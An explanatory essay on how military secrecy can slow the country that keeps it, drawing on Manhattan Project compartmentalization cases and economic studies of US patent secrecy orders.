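# How Military Secrecy Slows the Country That Keeps It

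## What military secrecy is and how it can slow the country that keeps it

Military secrecy limits who may learn about a country's weapons, its war plans and the research behind both. Its use in science is fairly new. Before 1940 the United States put almost no limits on the exchange of scientific and technical information, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter written for the officials who classify information at the US Department of Energy. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the first presidential order on classification in March 1940, and a 1951 order extended the power to classify to agencies outside the armed forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. Secrecy rules are meant to keep rivals from copying or countering what the country has, but they also keep information from its own scientists, firms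 and officers, which can slow the work the rules are meant to protect.

Suppose a government metals laboratory finds an alloy that stays strong at temperatures where other alloys soften. The laboratory wants it for missile parts, and officials make the recipe secret so that a rival country cannot copy it. A second laboratory, working for the same government, is building a jet engine whose turbine blades keep cracking in the heat. Its engineers have never heard of the alloy, and nobody who knows about the alloy knows about the blades. So the engineers spend two years on a cooling system they did not need, or they rediscover the alloy, or they run the engine cooler and the aircraft flies slower. Meanwhile, the rival gets the alloy a few years later than it would have from a journal article. Whether secrecy helped the country overall depends on which delay was longer and which mattered more,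 and nobody involved has enough information to judge.

Sometimes one laboratory's results do reach another that can use them. Northrop, an American aircraft maker, worked out how to use the theory of diffraction (the way waves scatter at edges) to reduce an aircraft's radar return. According to an article in War on the Rocks, this work was unclassified, and the Air Force made it available to Northrop's competitor Lockheed. From 1977 such research was kept under very tight secrecy, and sharing it this way would have required clearances and permission.

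### The forms that secrecy takes

Classification is a government's legal marking of information as secret. In the United States it rests almost entirely on presidential orders, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an authorized official may mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Officials may classify scientific and technological matters, but not basic research that has no clear tie to national security. Anyone who later copies or summarizes marked material must carry over the marking, and most secrets arise this way. In 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million decisions to carry over a marking, according to the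 Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*.

A person can see classified material only after an agency has found them eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance, and they have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need-to-know, meaning that their own task requires that particular information. Every engineer in the jet engine laboratory could therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and still never see the alloy. Whoever holds the information judges whether the person asking needs it, often without understanding that person's work. Worse, people can't request a report they don't know exists.

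Compartmentalization applies need-to-know to a whole project in advance. Managers divide the work into parts, and the staff of each part may not learn about the others, even though they are cleared colleagues on the same project. A special access program requires people of any rank to be on its own approved list, in addition to having ordinary clearance. Normally, only the heads of the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State departments, the director of national intelligence, the attorney general, and the chief deputy of any of these can create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level will not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small.

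These rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, but the government can use a secrecy order to restrict an invention it had no part in. If the head of a defense agency judges that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Orders last one year, and the agency can have them renewed each year indefinitely, under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. The Patent Office has almost no say in these decisions. In the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), members of Congress complained that it "waits table" for the defense agencies.

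A secrecy order shuts out everyone who would have read the patent. The mildest type lets the inventor file in certain foreign countries and mainly blocks unlawful exports, while another requires the application to be handled like a classified document, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 orders were in effect. Agencies added 356 that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40, according to Patent Office figures collected in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Few inventors challenge the orders, and the Patent Office expects about five petitions a year to lift one.

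Restricted publication is the loosest form of secrecy and needs no law. Researchers hold results back from journals or submit their drafts to an agency for review. In early 1940 a few American physicists voluntarily began to withhold papers on nuclear fission because they feared helping Nazi Germany, while continuing to send the results to other US researchers in the field. This shut out foreign readers and scientists in other fields, but the people most likely to use the results could still share them, so it probably slowed American research about as little as secrecy can.

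### How secrecy can slow its holder

Military secrecy first slows work inside the secret program, where colleagues cannot put their results together. Laboratories in open fields get much of their news from well-connected colleagues, called technological gatekeepers, who hear things outside and pass them on. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* reports that classified fields have no such go-between. Most information there travels in written reports, and need-to-know rules can stop a scientist from talking a problem through with an equally cleared colleague in the next group. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the wartime American program to build the atomic bomb) and enforced its internal secrecy, told a Senate committee in 1946 that a scientist does a better job the more he knows about related fields, and that the security rules were "decreasing, perhaps in some instances,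 his ability to do his best work". Groves thought the rules were justified anyway. His admission deserves more weight than the same complaint from a physicist who disliked the rules, because Groves wrote them.

People outside a secret program lose the chance to build on its results. In November 1963 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an application from Conductron, a Michigan firm that made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft. The tiles were also classified, apparently because a laboratory that analyzed one could have worked out how it responded to radar. By 1970 Conductron was telling the Air Force that the material would be ideal for certain commercial uses, mostly antenna design and anechoic chambers, which are rooms that absorb echoes. The Air Force declassified the tiles that September, partly because destroying the classified scrap would have cost around $650,000.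 The secrecy order stayed in force until February 1975, so the written account of the invention remained hidden for more than four years after the tiles were declassified. The patent was not published until 1976.

Secrecy also holds back fields far from the one that produced a result, and nobody can say in advance which ones. Galvani's experiments on frogs' legs eventually contributed to long-distance communication. An official deciding whether to classify a result can make a fair guess at how an enemy would use it. It is much harder to guess how someone in an unrelated field at home would use it, and that person isn't there to argue for its release.

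A weapon's intended users may also not know that it exists. The officers who plan operations, train crews or write the requirements for the next system are often not among the few people given access to a special access program. They therefore cannot plan for the weapon, and its builders do not learn what changes those officers would have wanted.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Any competent reader in the world can check published work, while a classified report goes to a handful of people, perhaps none of them expert in that exact specialty and some of them with a stake in the project. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* describes how the British navy, working in secret in 1912 and 1913, chose the inferior system for aiming its guns, largely because of that secrecy. The choice hurt the navy at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

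Groups that cannot see each other's results also repeat each other's work. Classification is meant partly to make an adversary use its resources to rediscover what a country already knows, but it can make people who work for that country's own government do the same. The country also loses the new work those people would otherwise have done.

Secrecy also slows work in general. It requires secure rooms, secure telephones and clearance investigations, and some scientists turn down classified jobs because they could not publish. One estimate attributes as much as half the cost of a classified development project to information security, but *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* concedes that nobody has quantified the indirect costs well.

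Secrecy also has benefits. It delays rivals who want to copy. American physicists kept secret an accurate measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and German physicists, who had measured it wrongly, never seriously pursued graphite (a form of carbon) for their reactors. Secrecy also delays countermeasures, because an enemy who cannot get hold of a radar-absorbing tile cannot tune a radar to defeat it. Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that secrecy protects risky projects from early interference. In their model, research teams use it to try bold ideas that managers in an open agency would refuse for fear of political damage. Whether secrecy delays a rival more than it delays the country that keeps it depends on how fast each side is moving.

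### Why the cost is hard to measure

Hardly anyone disputes that these losses happen, but people disagree about their size. To measure how much secrecy slowed the alloy's owners, one would have to compare the engines they built while the recipe was secret with those they would have built over the same years had it been published. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) describes a similar experiment for patents, comparing the same invention under secrecy and under disclosure, and calls it infeasible. The losses also leave no record, because an engineer who never heard of the alloy cannot report missing it. As de Rassenfosse, an economist, said in EPFL's *New study on the impact of patent disclosure on follow-on inventions* (2024), "We usually do not observe inventions kept secret".

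Comparing secret work with open work does not get around this, because officials decide what to classify by how much damage a release would do. The most important work is therefore the most likely to be secret, and it also tends to get the most money and the best people. The Manhattan Project moved fast under strict compartments, but it also had most of the top nuclear physicists and chemists in the Allied countries, so its speed is poor evidence that compartments do no harm. The bias can also run the other way. A research manager at a US weapons laboratory once remarked that unclassified fields showed far more progress than classified ones. That may be true, but unclassified fields also have far more people in them, and a subject like warhead design offers civilians little to develop.

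Much of the remaining evidence is testimony. A 1946 report on the American scientific effort in the war concluded that "our secrecy merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage." Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development, had argued in 1945 that science would advance faster if the government let its knowledge spread. Their testimony deserves some weight because they had seen secrecy from the inside. But many scientists of the time badly wanted to return to publishing, which may have influenced their views, and we can't tell from such judgments whether the delay was a month or two years.

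Better evidence would come from a change in secrecy that was unrelated to how promising the technology was, and from a record of what people did afterwards. Civilian patent law provides both. American inventors could once keep an application secret until the Patent Office granted the patent. For applications filed from November 29, 2000, a new law required publication 18 months after filing, which cut the average period of secrecy by about two years (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018, *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*). Patenting and research spending then rose, according to CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had warned the Senate that early disclosure would stifle invention. Weapons laboratories are very different from firms protected by patents, so we can't assume the result applies to them, but it shows that a change in secrecy can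 have measurable effects.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied the effect of military secrecy by comparing closely matched patents. Inventors cannot cite a secret application, so the study looked at the older patents that the application had itself cited. It matched each of these with patents from the same technology class and filing year that had the same number of citations up to the secrecy order, but had been cited by an application that stayed open. If secrecy orders interrupt a line of invention, fewer later patents should cite the older patents behind the secret applications. Where the order lasted at least three years, those older patents drew about 41 percent fewer citations than their matches while it was in force. Where it lasted less than a year, there was no detectable difference. None was expected, because the Patent Office at that time published nothing before grant, so the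 open applications were hidden at first too. The lack of a difference for short orders makes the 41 percent result much more believable.

The study covers only orders that the government eventually lifted, so selection remains a problem where the stakes are highest, among inventions the government still thinks too dangerous to release. A fall in domestic invention also does not show whether an order was a mistake, because that loss must be weighed against what the order kept from rivals. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2019) examined both effects in the Second World War and found that secrecy orders impeded follow-on invention and also appear to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

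Most military secrets were never part of a patent application, so the only evidence on them comes from histories. A history can be good evidence that secrecy caused a delay if records show that one group had a result, that another group in the same country needed it, and that a secrecy rule, rather than rivalry between services or inertia, kept the second group from getting it. Dates help most, because historians can use them to measure the delay instead of relying on complaints about it. A secret project that ran late is weak evidence by itself, since open projects often run late too.

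## Compartments inside the Manhattan Project

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb resented the project's internal secrecy, and one of them blamed it for delaying the bomb by about a year and a half. Enough dates and witness accounts survive to check several of these complaints, and some are better supported than others.

### How Groves divided the work

The Army took over the bomb work from a civilian committee in 1942, and General Groves took command that September. Much of the research was done at three sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago studied nuclear chain reactions and plutonium. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in bombs, from the far more common uranium-238. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs.

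Groves applied need-to-know to all of them, and managers forbade workers to discuss their jobs with anyone except designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, and he alone knew the whole project. But at the 1954 hearing on Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, Groves testified that anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to bypass their superiors and telephone him directly. Most of the staff, though, knew too little about the project to recognize such a delay.

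How much people could learn depended on their site and rank. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a lecture he gave three decades later, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be. He said the people under them had no idea what they were doing.

Chicago was more open, at least to Feynman. Shortly before Los Alamos opened in 1943, his group leader at Princeton sent him to Chicago to find out everything he could. He was to go to each group, say that he had come to work with them, learn their problem well enough to start on it, and then move on to the next. When he returned, he could tell the Princeton physicists how much energy the bomb would release and what it would be like. In one group he suggested a different method, and the man explaining the problem used it to solve in half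 an hour something the group had worked on for three months. The episode shows what an outsider can contribute, but Feynman mentions no rule that had kept outsiders away before him.

Los Alamos had the most open discussion. Its director, Oppenheimer, insisted on a weekly colloquium where scientists from different groups could hear about each other's work, because he thought they could not solve the hard problems otherwise. Groves could tolerate this because the laboratory was so isolated. Until the fall of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies, and a scientist who wanted to visit another site needed Oppenheimer's permission and clearance from the security office, according to the Department of Energy. Censors read the mail. But the open discussion also gave a spy like the physicist Klaus Fuchs more to pass on.

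Even inside the fence, the colloquium was for scientists. According to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, one person who did calculations for the theorist Robert Serber knew that the work involved a lot of mathematics and might end the war quickly, and did not ask to know more.

### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the Chicago laboratory, made the largest claim. On December 10, 1945, he told a Senate committee that keeping scientists in compartments had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months. When a senator pressed him, Szilard guessed that the bomb could have been ready around the spring of 1944, before the Allied invasion of France and in time to use against Germany.

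Szilard's main complaint was that compartments kept American scientists from realizing that a uranium bomb was practical. To realize this, somebody had to know roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would take and also how much a plant could separate. Szilard said the Americans should have put "2 and 2" together by the fall of 1940. British scientists, who had no such compartments, did work it out, and they told Washington in the middle of 1941. Without that luck, he thought, the Americans might have missed it entirely, as the Germans did.

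The dates fit Szilard's claim fairly well. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the government released in August 1945, Vannevar Bush, who by then oversaw the uranium work, learned of the British optimism in the summer of 1941 and took the question to Roosevelt that fall, and the government decided to enlarge the program in December. From the fall of 1940 to December 1941 is about fourteen months, and from the spring of 1944 to the first bomb test in July 1945 is about fifteen. Szilard was in effect assuming that starting the project fourteen months earlier would have finished it earlier by about the same amount. That is generous for a project that had to build enormous factories using processes nobody had tried at that scale.

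There were certainly barriers, but it is harder to show that compartments caused the late start. In June 1940 the government's Uranium Committee came under a new civilian body, the National Defense Research Committee, whose rules required strict compartmentalization. Szilard, Enrico Fermi, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller had been among the first to press for the work, but none of them had a seat on the reorganized committee. One member did consult Wigner and Teller often, with the chairman's authorization.

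But money was also short. In June 1940 a group of advisers that included Szilard recommended experiments that would cost about $140,000. The first contract, signed that November, was for $40,000. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 for all sixteen uranium projects, while the budget for the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran to several million dollars. The Americans also lacked a measurement they needed. A bomb needs uranium-235 to fission with fast neutrons, and as Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, physicists could not do the necessary experiments without enriched samples. Smyth gives new measurements of how readily uranium-235 fissions as one reason that scientists asked for another review in September 1941. Szilard could have answered that money was short because officials did not yet believe in the bomb, and that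 the missed deduction would have convinced them. That may be right, but it depends on a guess about how officials would have responded to an argument they never heard.

In the summer of 1941, Bush and his colleague James Conant saw a draft of the British review, but the National Academy of Sciences committee studying the same question for them did not, although it could have used the draft. Smyth points out that this made the two reviews independent, which has some value when both come out in favor. Not sharing the draft can't have caused much delay either, because Bush took the British view to Roosevelt before the Academy committee delivered its third report in November.

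Szilard's main complaints also concerned the months before the Army ran the work, so Groves's rules cannot have caused those problems. Secrecy in this field began partly with Szilard himself. In the 1930s he persuaded the British government to keep one of his patents secret because he feared it could lead to explosives, and in 1939 his circle tried to get physicists everywhere to stop publishing on fission. These efforts were consistent with his complaints, because he wanted the physicists of a few friendly countries to share everything with each other and nothing with anyone else. Los Alamos later did roughly the same among its own scientists.

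He did make one complaint about the wartime project, telling the senators that security rules had kept Americans from discussing plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, who then developed a better process. This is plausible, but it rests on his word. He also had reason to dislike Groves, who distrusted him and in June 1943 kept him under surveillance after security officials had recommended stopping, according to the Department of Energy. But he was already impatient during the war, and in January 1944 he wrote to Bush urging him to speed up the work.

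### The Navy's uranium process

The Navy's work on uranium makes a better test, because we know what the Navy and the Manhattan Project each had and when. Oak Ridge had two main plants for separating uranium-235. Y-12 used magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms curved more sharply. K-25 pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, used another method, liquid thermal diffusion. He put a liquid uranium compound in the narrow gap between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter molecules drift toward the hot wall and rise with the warm liquid, so slightly enriched uranium collects at the top.

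Abelson worked apart from the Army's project. Roosevelt had instructed that the bomb be an Army program and that the Navy stay out of its deliberations, and the Navy wanted atomic power mainly for submarines, according to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*. The Naval Submarine League says the Navy's research was isolated from the Army project and competed with it. Ross Gunn, who championed the work at the Naval Research Laboratory, had to struggle with the Army for supplies, even though he had sat on the government's Uranium Committee in 1940. The bomb project did use the Navy's method of making uranium hexafluoride, the compound Abelson used in his pipes. He was the first person in the United States to make large amounts of it, according to the page for the Nuclear Museum's *Philip Abelson's Interview (1966)*.

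By the spring of 1944 both main Oak Ridge plants were in serious trouble. Abelson heard that they were far behind schedule and sent word to Oppenheimer, according to the Nuclear Museum. Abelson's uranium was much too weakly enriched for a bomb, but he suggested feeding it into the Oak Ridge plants, which would then have less separating to do. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves late in April. Groves was not up to date on the Navy's work, but he saw the point at once and sent a group to Philadelphia, where Abelson was building a plant with 100 columns. The group concluded that Oak Ridge could have its own plant running by early 1945, because the power station for K-25 was almost finished and could supply the steam. Groves gave the contractor ninety days to bring 2,142 columns on line at the new plant, which the Army called S-50. Its first columns were running before the end of 1944.

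The case is more complicated than one group holding a result that another group needed, because the leaders of the bomb project had known about Abelson's research for almost two years. Bush and Conant received reports on it in the summer of 1942 and decided that it would take too long to make a major contribution. Bush visited Abelson in January 1943 and encouraged the Navy to support him better. A thorough review soon afterwards recommended expanding the work but not using it to replace gaseous diffusion, the K-25 process, whose theory physicists understood better.

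The reviewers judged thermal diffusion as a complete route to bomb material, and on that question they were probably right. No one acted on the idea that a weak process could feed a stronger one until 1944. The people most likely to think of this were the engineers at Oak Ridge and the physicists at Los Alamos who were waiting for the uranium, and Oppenheimer seems to have learned how well thermal diffusion worked only when Abelson got word to him. So secrecy probably did some harm here, but so did a presidential decision to shut out the Navy and a technical judgment made by people who had the facts.

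The delay was at most about fifteen months, from the review in early 1943 to Oppenheimer's letter. It was probably much shorter, because Abelson did not start building his Philadelphia plant until January 1944, and nobody had much need for his uranium until the other plants ran into trouble.

Groves came to regret the late start on thermal diffusion. He remembered Oppenheimer telling him that they had made a terrible blunder, and he agreed. In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, he wrote that if he had appreciated thermal diffusion, he would have started much sooner and built a bigger and better plant, which would have had an appreciable effect on the output of uranium-235 in June and July 1945. The claim is believable because it counts against him, but the gain he described was modest. More uranium in the last two months before Hiroshima might have brought the uranium bomb forward by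 some weeks, but it would not have helped the plutonium bomb that Los Alamos tested in July 1945.

### What Oak Ridge did not know about neutrons

Feynman recalled that the staff at Oak Ridge had to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, but they never got it right, even with instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè said the only solution was for him to go and watch them work. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all the information from Los Alamos in one place, but Segrè insisted and eventually went.

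As he walked through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they meant to handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. They said yes. He then asked whether it might explode, which nobody there had considered.

The Army had considered the risk of an accidental chain reaction at its uranium plant. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms as Feynman remembered it, and that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are far better at causing fission. In water, a hundredth of that amount might be enough for a chain reaction. It would not go off like a bomb, but the radiation could kill the people nearby.

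Oppenheimer had Segrè survey the whole Oak Ridge plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely be kept together. Feynman then visited the plant and found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the same wall, and neutrons pass through walls. The staff could easily fix the problems by spacing the boxes out and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

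The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff the safety rules without the reasons. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them and, as Oppenheimer had advised, said that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed. Once the engineers knew how neutrons behaved, they set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plants. When Feynman came back a few months later, they showed him blueprints for a new plant and said that no single stuck valve could let a dangerous amount build up. He pointed to a symbol he guessed was a valve and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found that the design still had a flaw.

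This is the clearest case of compartments doing damage, because the Army's rule was written policy, an officer invoked it, and a named person had to overcome it. But the only actual harm was the bad measurements, and Feynman doesn't say how much delay they caused. The accident was avoided, though a serious one would have killed people and could have stopped uranium production for months. That was a large risk to run to keep elementary facts about neutrons from the people handling the uranium.

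### The computing group

Los Alamos had to predict how an implosion bomb would behave. In this kind of bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it goes critical. The calculations were far too long for people with desk calculators, so the laboratory ordered IBM punch-card machines, which businesses used for accounting. Operators carried decks of cards from one machine to the next, and each machine performed one step, such as adding or multiplying, on every card.

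Secrecy caused a little trouble before the machines ran. IBM was not allowed to know where they were going, so it could not send anyone to assemble them. It named its best maintenance man, whom the Army had already drafted. The Army sent him to Los Alamos, but he arrived three days after the machines. Feynman and two colleagues put most of them together from the wiring diagrams. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports that the group began its first calculation within a week of delivery, so the delay was a few days at most.

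The operators included young soldiers the Army had picked from all over the country for their engineering ability. It sent them to Los Alamos, put them in barracks and told them nothing about the work. They spent their days punching numbers they did not understand. When Feynman took over, the group had finished three problems in nine months. He thought the men had to know what they were doing, and Oppenheimer got special permission from the security office to tell them. Feynman says they were transformed. They invented better methods, worked at night without supervision, and finished nine problems in the next three months.

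Archer's history broadly supports Feynman's numbers. The group went from less than one problem a month to three a month, the rate Feynman gives, completing twelve from April to July 1945. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives a smaller improvement, from three months per calculation to less than three weeks.

Several other things had changed, though. The original machines could multiply only two numbers at a time and could not divide. In November 1944 the group began using special models that multiplied three numbers at once, and two of these machines could also divide. In January 1945 the laboratory moved Stanley Frankel, who had started the operation, to another group. He had become so fascinated by the machines that he was working out how to make one print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had, while nobody supervised the work. Feynman replaced him, with help from the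 physicist Nicholas Metropolis. The group also began to run two or three problems at once, using cards of different colors, so machines no longer sat idle while a single deck went around.

The colored cards, which let the group run problems side by side, could explain roughly a threefold speedup, leaving another factor of three to explain. At three problems a month, with three running at once, each problem took about a month from start to finish. Earlier, if the group ran one at a time, each took about three months. Archer calls the parallel running "a major part" of the speedup, but he credits it to the operators, who came up with it after Feynman had told them what the work was for. If he is right, the parallel running was partly a result of lifting the secrecy, not a rival explanation for the gain. Feynman says only that "we" figured it out.

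The timing also supports Feynman's account. The faster multipliers had been running for months and Frankel had been gone since January, yet the group completed no problems in March 1945, and then its output jumped. But Archer says only that the talk was probably in April, and seems to base that partly on the lack of completed problems in March, so the dates are weaker evidence than they look. The group could also have completed nothing that month because several problems were half finished.

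The best evidence is a trick that the operators invented shortly before the bomb test. The physicist Christie needed a result for the final design within about a month, so the group ran only that problem on the machines. Until then, when a machine made an error, the group had gone back and redone the work. The operators noticed that an error on one card spoiled only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, and a few more in each cycle after that. So they kept the full deck of about fifty cards running and sent a small deck of about ten cards, covering the damaged area, through the machines behind it. The small deck moved faster, caught up, and replaced the bad numbers. The operators came up with this while Feynman was away for three days after his wife's death. People who saw only meaningless numbers could hardly have thought of the method, because it depends on knowing how one number affects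 another.

Keeping the operators ignorant very likely slowed the computing, perhaps by a factor of two or more, for something like a year. It's much less clear that it slowed the bomb. The group finished the final calculation in time for the test, and Feynman doesn't claim that the test would have come sooner if the earlier calculations had gone faster. Faster calculations might have helped the designers settle on a design earlier, but nobody has shown that the designers were waiting for them.

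### Groves's defense

Groves admitted that his rules had a drawback, but he thought they made the project as a whole faster. In his memoir he argued that each person should know everything needed for the job and nothing else, and that this improved efficiency by keeping people at their own tasks. He wrote that the project existed to make a weapon, not to satisfy the curiosity of the people in it.

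The argument that compartments kept scientists on task has some merit. Physicists do get drawn into interesting side problems, and a wartime project full of them could lose a lot of time that way. But the best example at Los Alamos is Frankel's preoccupation with computing arctangents, which he did inside his own compartment, on a machine he was responsible for. No rule about other people's secrets would have stopped him. The operators, meanwhile, became more devoted to their task after they learned what it was for. By Groves's own rule they should probably have known all along, since they turned out to need the information. Need-to-know is hard to apply because someone must decide in advance what a job requires, and security officers at both Oak Ridge and Los Alamos had underestimated it.

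A better defense of Groves is the size of the project. In *Groves and the Scientists*, Goldberg (1995), a historian who was writing a biography of Groves, argued that popular histories emphasize the brilliance of the scientists, especially at Los Alamos. Groves understood, as these histories tend not to, that the scientists' contributions were crucial but were only one of many critical parts of the project, all of which he was responsible for. A rule that annoyed physicists and made them somewhat less efficient could therefore still be reasonable for the project as a whole.

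A month lost in one group postponed the bomb only if everything else was waiting for that group. The uranium bomb was waiting for uranium, so the slow start on S-50 is the documented delay most likely to have held up the project, though compartments were only part of the reason for it. The computing group's slow year is also well documented, but its effect on the date of the bomb is unknown. Szilard was right that the United States started late, but it is his assertion that compartments were the reason and that they set the work back eighteen months. The recorded delays from Groves's own rules would add up to weeks or perhaps a few months, and the rules also created a risk at Oak Ridge that could have caused a far longer delay.

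## Patent secrecy orders and the inventions that did not follow

The Manhattan Project's compartments kept information from people who already worked for the government. During the same war, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, including some from inventors who had no government work. Most of the orders ended on the same day in 1945, which lets economists estimate how secrecy affected later inventions.

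### How a wartime order worked

Congress first let the Patent Office keep inventions secret in 1917, and it revived the power in July 1940, before the country entered the war. Gross, of Duke University, reconstructed the procedure from agency records. Each application went to one of 65 examining divisions, according to its subject. If the division's head thought it touched on national defense, he forwarded it to a special office where technical staff from four agencies could read it: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). As soon as one agency recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order and stopped examining the application.

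The inventor received a form letter forbidding any disclosure without permission. The penalties for violating it were a fine, prison and loss of the patent. The letter suggested that the inventor offer the invention to the government, and it provided no way to appeal.

Lifting an order was harder than imposing one. All four agencies had to agree, which could take two to six months, and an official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. One reviewer said he asked whether the invention bore directly on the war and whether the enemy could use the information, but not what American firms might have done with it.

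A secrecy order could even keep an invention from the armed forces. Gross (2019) explains in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, an earlier version of the study, that applications were private property and the reviewers had sworn not to divulge what they read. The Army's lawyers acknowledged in 1945 that an important invention could "rest in the Patent Office unexploited" if its owner did not offer it to the government. Army lists record 5,957 inventions that owners did offer, a little over half of the total. The lists may be incomplete, but a few thousand inventions probably sat in the files, where neither industry nor the military could use them.

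Over the whole war, the Patent Office put about one in 25 patent applications under a secrecy order. In radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, the share exceeded half in the peak years. On August 30, 1945, agency officials met to discuss ending the program. The War Department wanted to keep some inventions secret, so the agencies got 90 days to list exceptions, and all other orders ended on November 30. By the end of the year, fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear energy.

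### Comparing early orders with late ones

Gross measured follow-on invention by patent citations, which are references in a later patent to earlier ones that it resembles. Patent examiners supplied most of these references at the time. Secret patents went on to collect about one and a half times as many citations as others from the same field and year. But reviewers had picked out the important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would make secrecy look good.

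So Gross used the orders' common end date instead. An application from the summer of 1940 could stay secret for more than five years, but one from the spring of 1945 for only months. On average, an order delayed the patent by about two and a half years for 1940 applications and by no detectable amount for 1945 ones.

Comparing two pairs of radar patents, one pair from 1940 and one from 1945, can show whether long secrecy holds a patent back. One patent in each pair was secret, and it was probably the more important invention. The secret patent from 1945 was not secret for long, so its advantage over its partner shows roughly how much better a secret patent does when the secrecy is brief. If the secret patent from 1940 lacks the same advantage, its long secrecy is the likely reason.

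Gross found this pattern among owners who had no research contract with OSRD. He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in archives, excluding the Manhattan Project's, and 6,353 of them had become patents by 1979. Secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left open, while those from 1945 were about 6.4 points more likely. The difference between the two years is 12.9 points, or 14.0 in another version of the calculation. Gross describes it as "nearly 15%", but it is a difference in percentage points, and about 86 percent of all the patents in this comparison received at least one citation.

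Gross also estimated that secret patents from 1945 drew about 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940. This larger gap lay mostly in whether a patent got its first or second citation, and Gross could detect no difference in the chance of reaching higher counts. Later inventors seem to have built on the most fruitful inventions despite the wait.

Two checks support the result. Secrecy should not stop owners from building on their own inventions, and their citations of their own patents show no such pattern. Patents that officials reviewed and left open do not show it either. However, reviewers may have become choosier during the war, which would mean the secret patents of 1945 were better inventions. The share of reviewed applications that became secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. If reviewers had loosened their standards, the later secret patents would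 have been weaker, and Gross would have understated the harm. If examiners had instead begun to forward only stronger applications, he would have overstated it. Features that predict citations, such as a patent's length, hardly changed, so a large shift in either direction is unlikely.

The Patent Office began printing citations only in February 1947, so the data miss any wartime follow-on invention that was patented before then. De Rassenfosse and colleagues criticize the study for this gap and ask why temporary wartime secrecy should have affected citations after the war. Gross answers that the shortfall appears among patents filed three or four years after the secret one and then fades. For an invention from 1940, that means 1943 and 1944, when outsiders could not read about it. Later inventors cited it about as readily as any other, so the country lost several years of follow-on work,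 but the effect was not permanent.

Because of the missing citations, Gross also traced words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, such as "semiconductor", "radar" and "penicillin". Among patents from owners without OSRD contracts, words that entered through a secret patent in 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than other new words of that year, but the gap had disappeared by 1943. This is modest support because fewer than 100 words came from secret patents, but it doesn't depend on when the Patent Office began printing citations.

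### Companies that left their fields

Secrecy orders also made companies less likely to patent in the same fields after the war. Gross compared companies by what share of their wartime applications in a field was placed under orders, allowing for their prewar patenting. A company with all its applications in a field under orders was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–1950 than one with almost none, and the gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. Among companies with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the gap was 67 points in the first five years.

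Companies might have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks this less likely because large companies would then have reacted more than small ones, and the opposite happened. The companies with the most applications under secrecy orders might also have moved into military products that nobody wanted in peacetime. Limiting the study to companies that had patented in the field before 1940 reduces this concern but doesn't fully rule it out.

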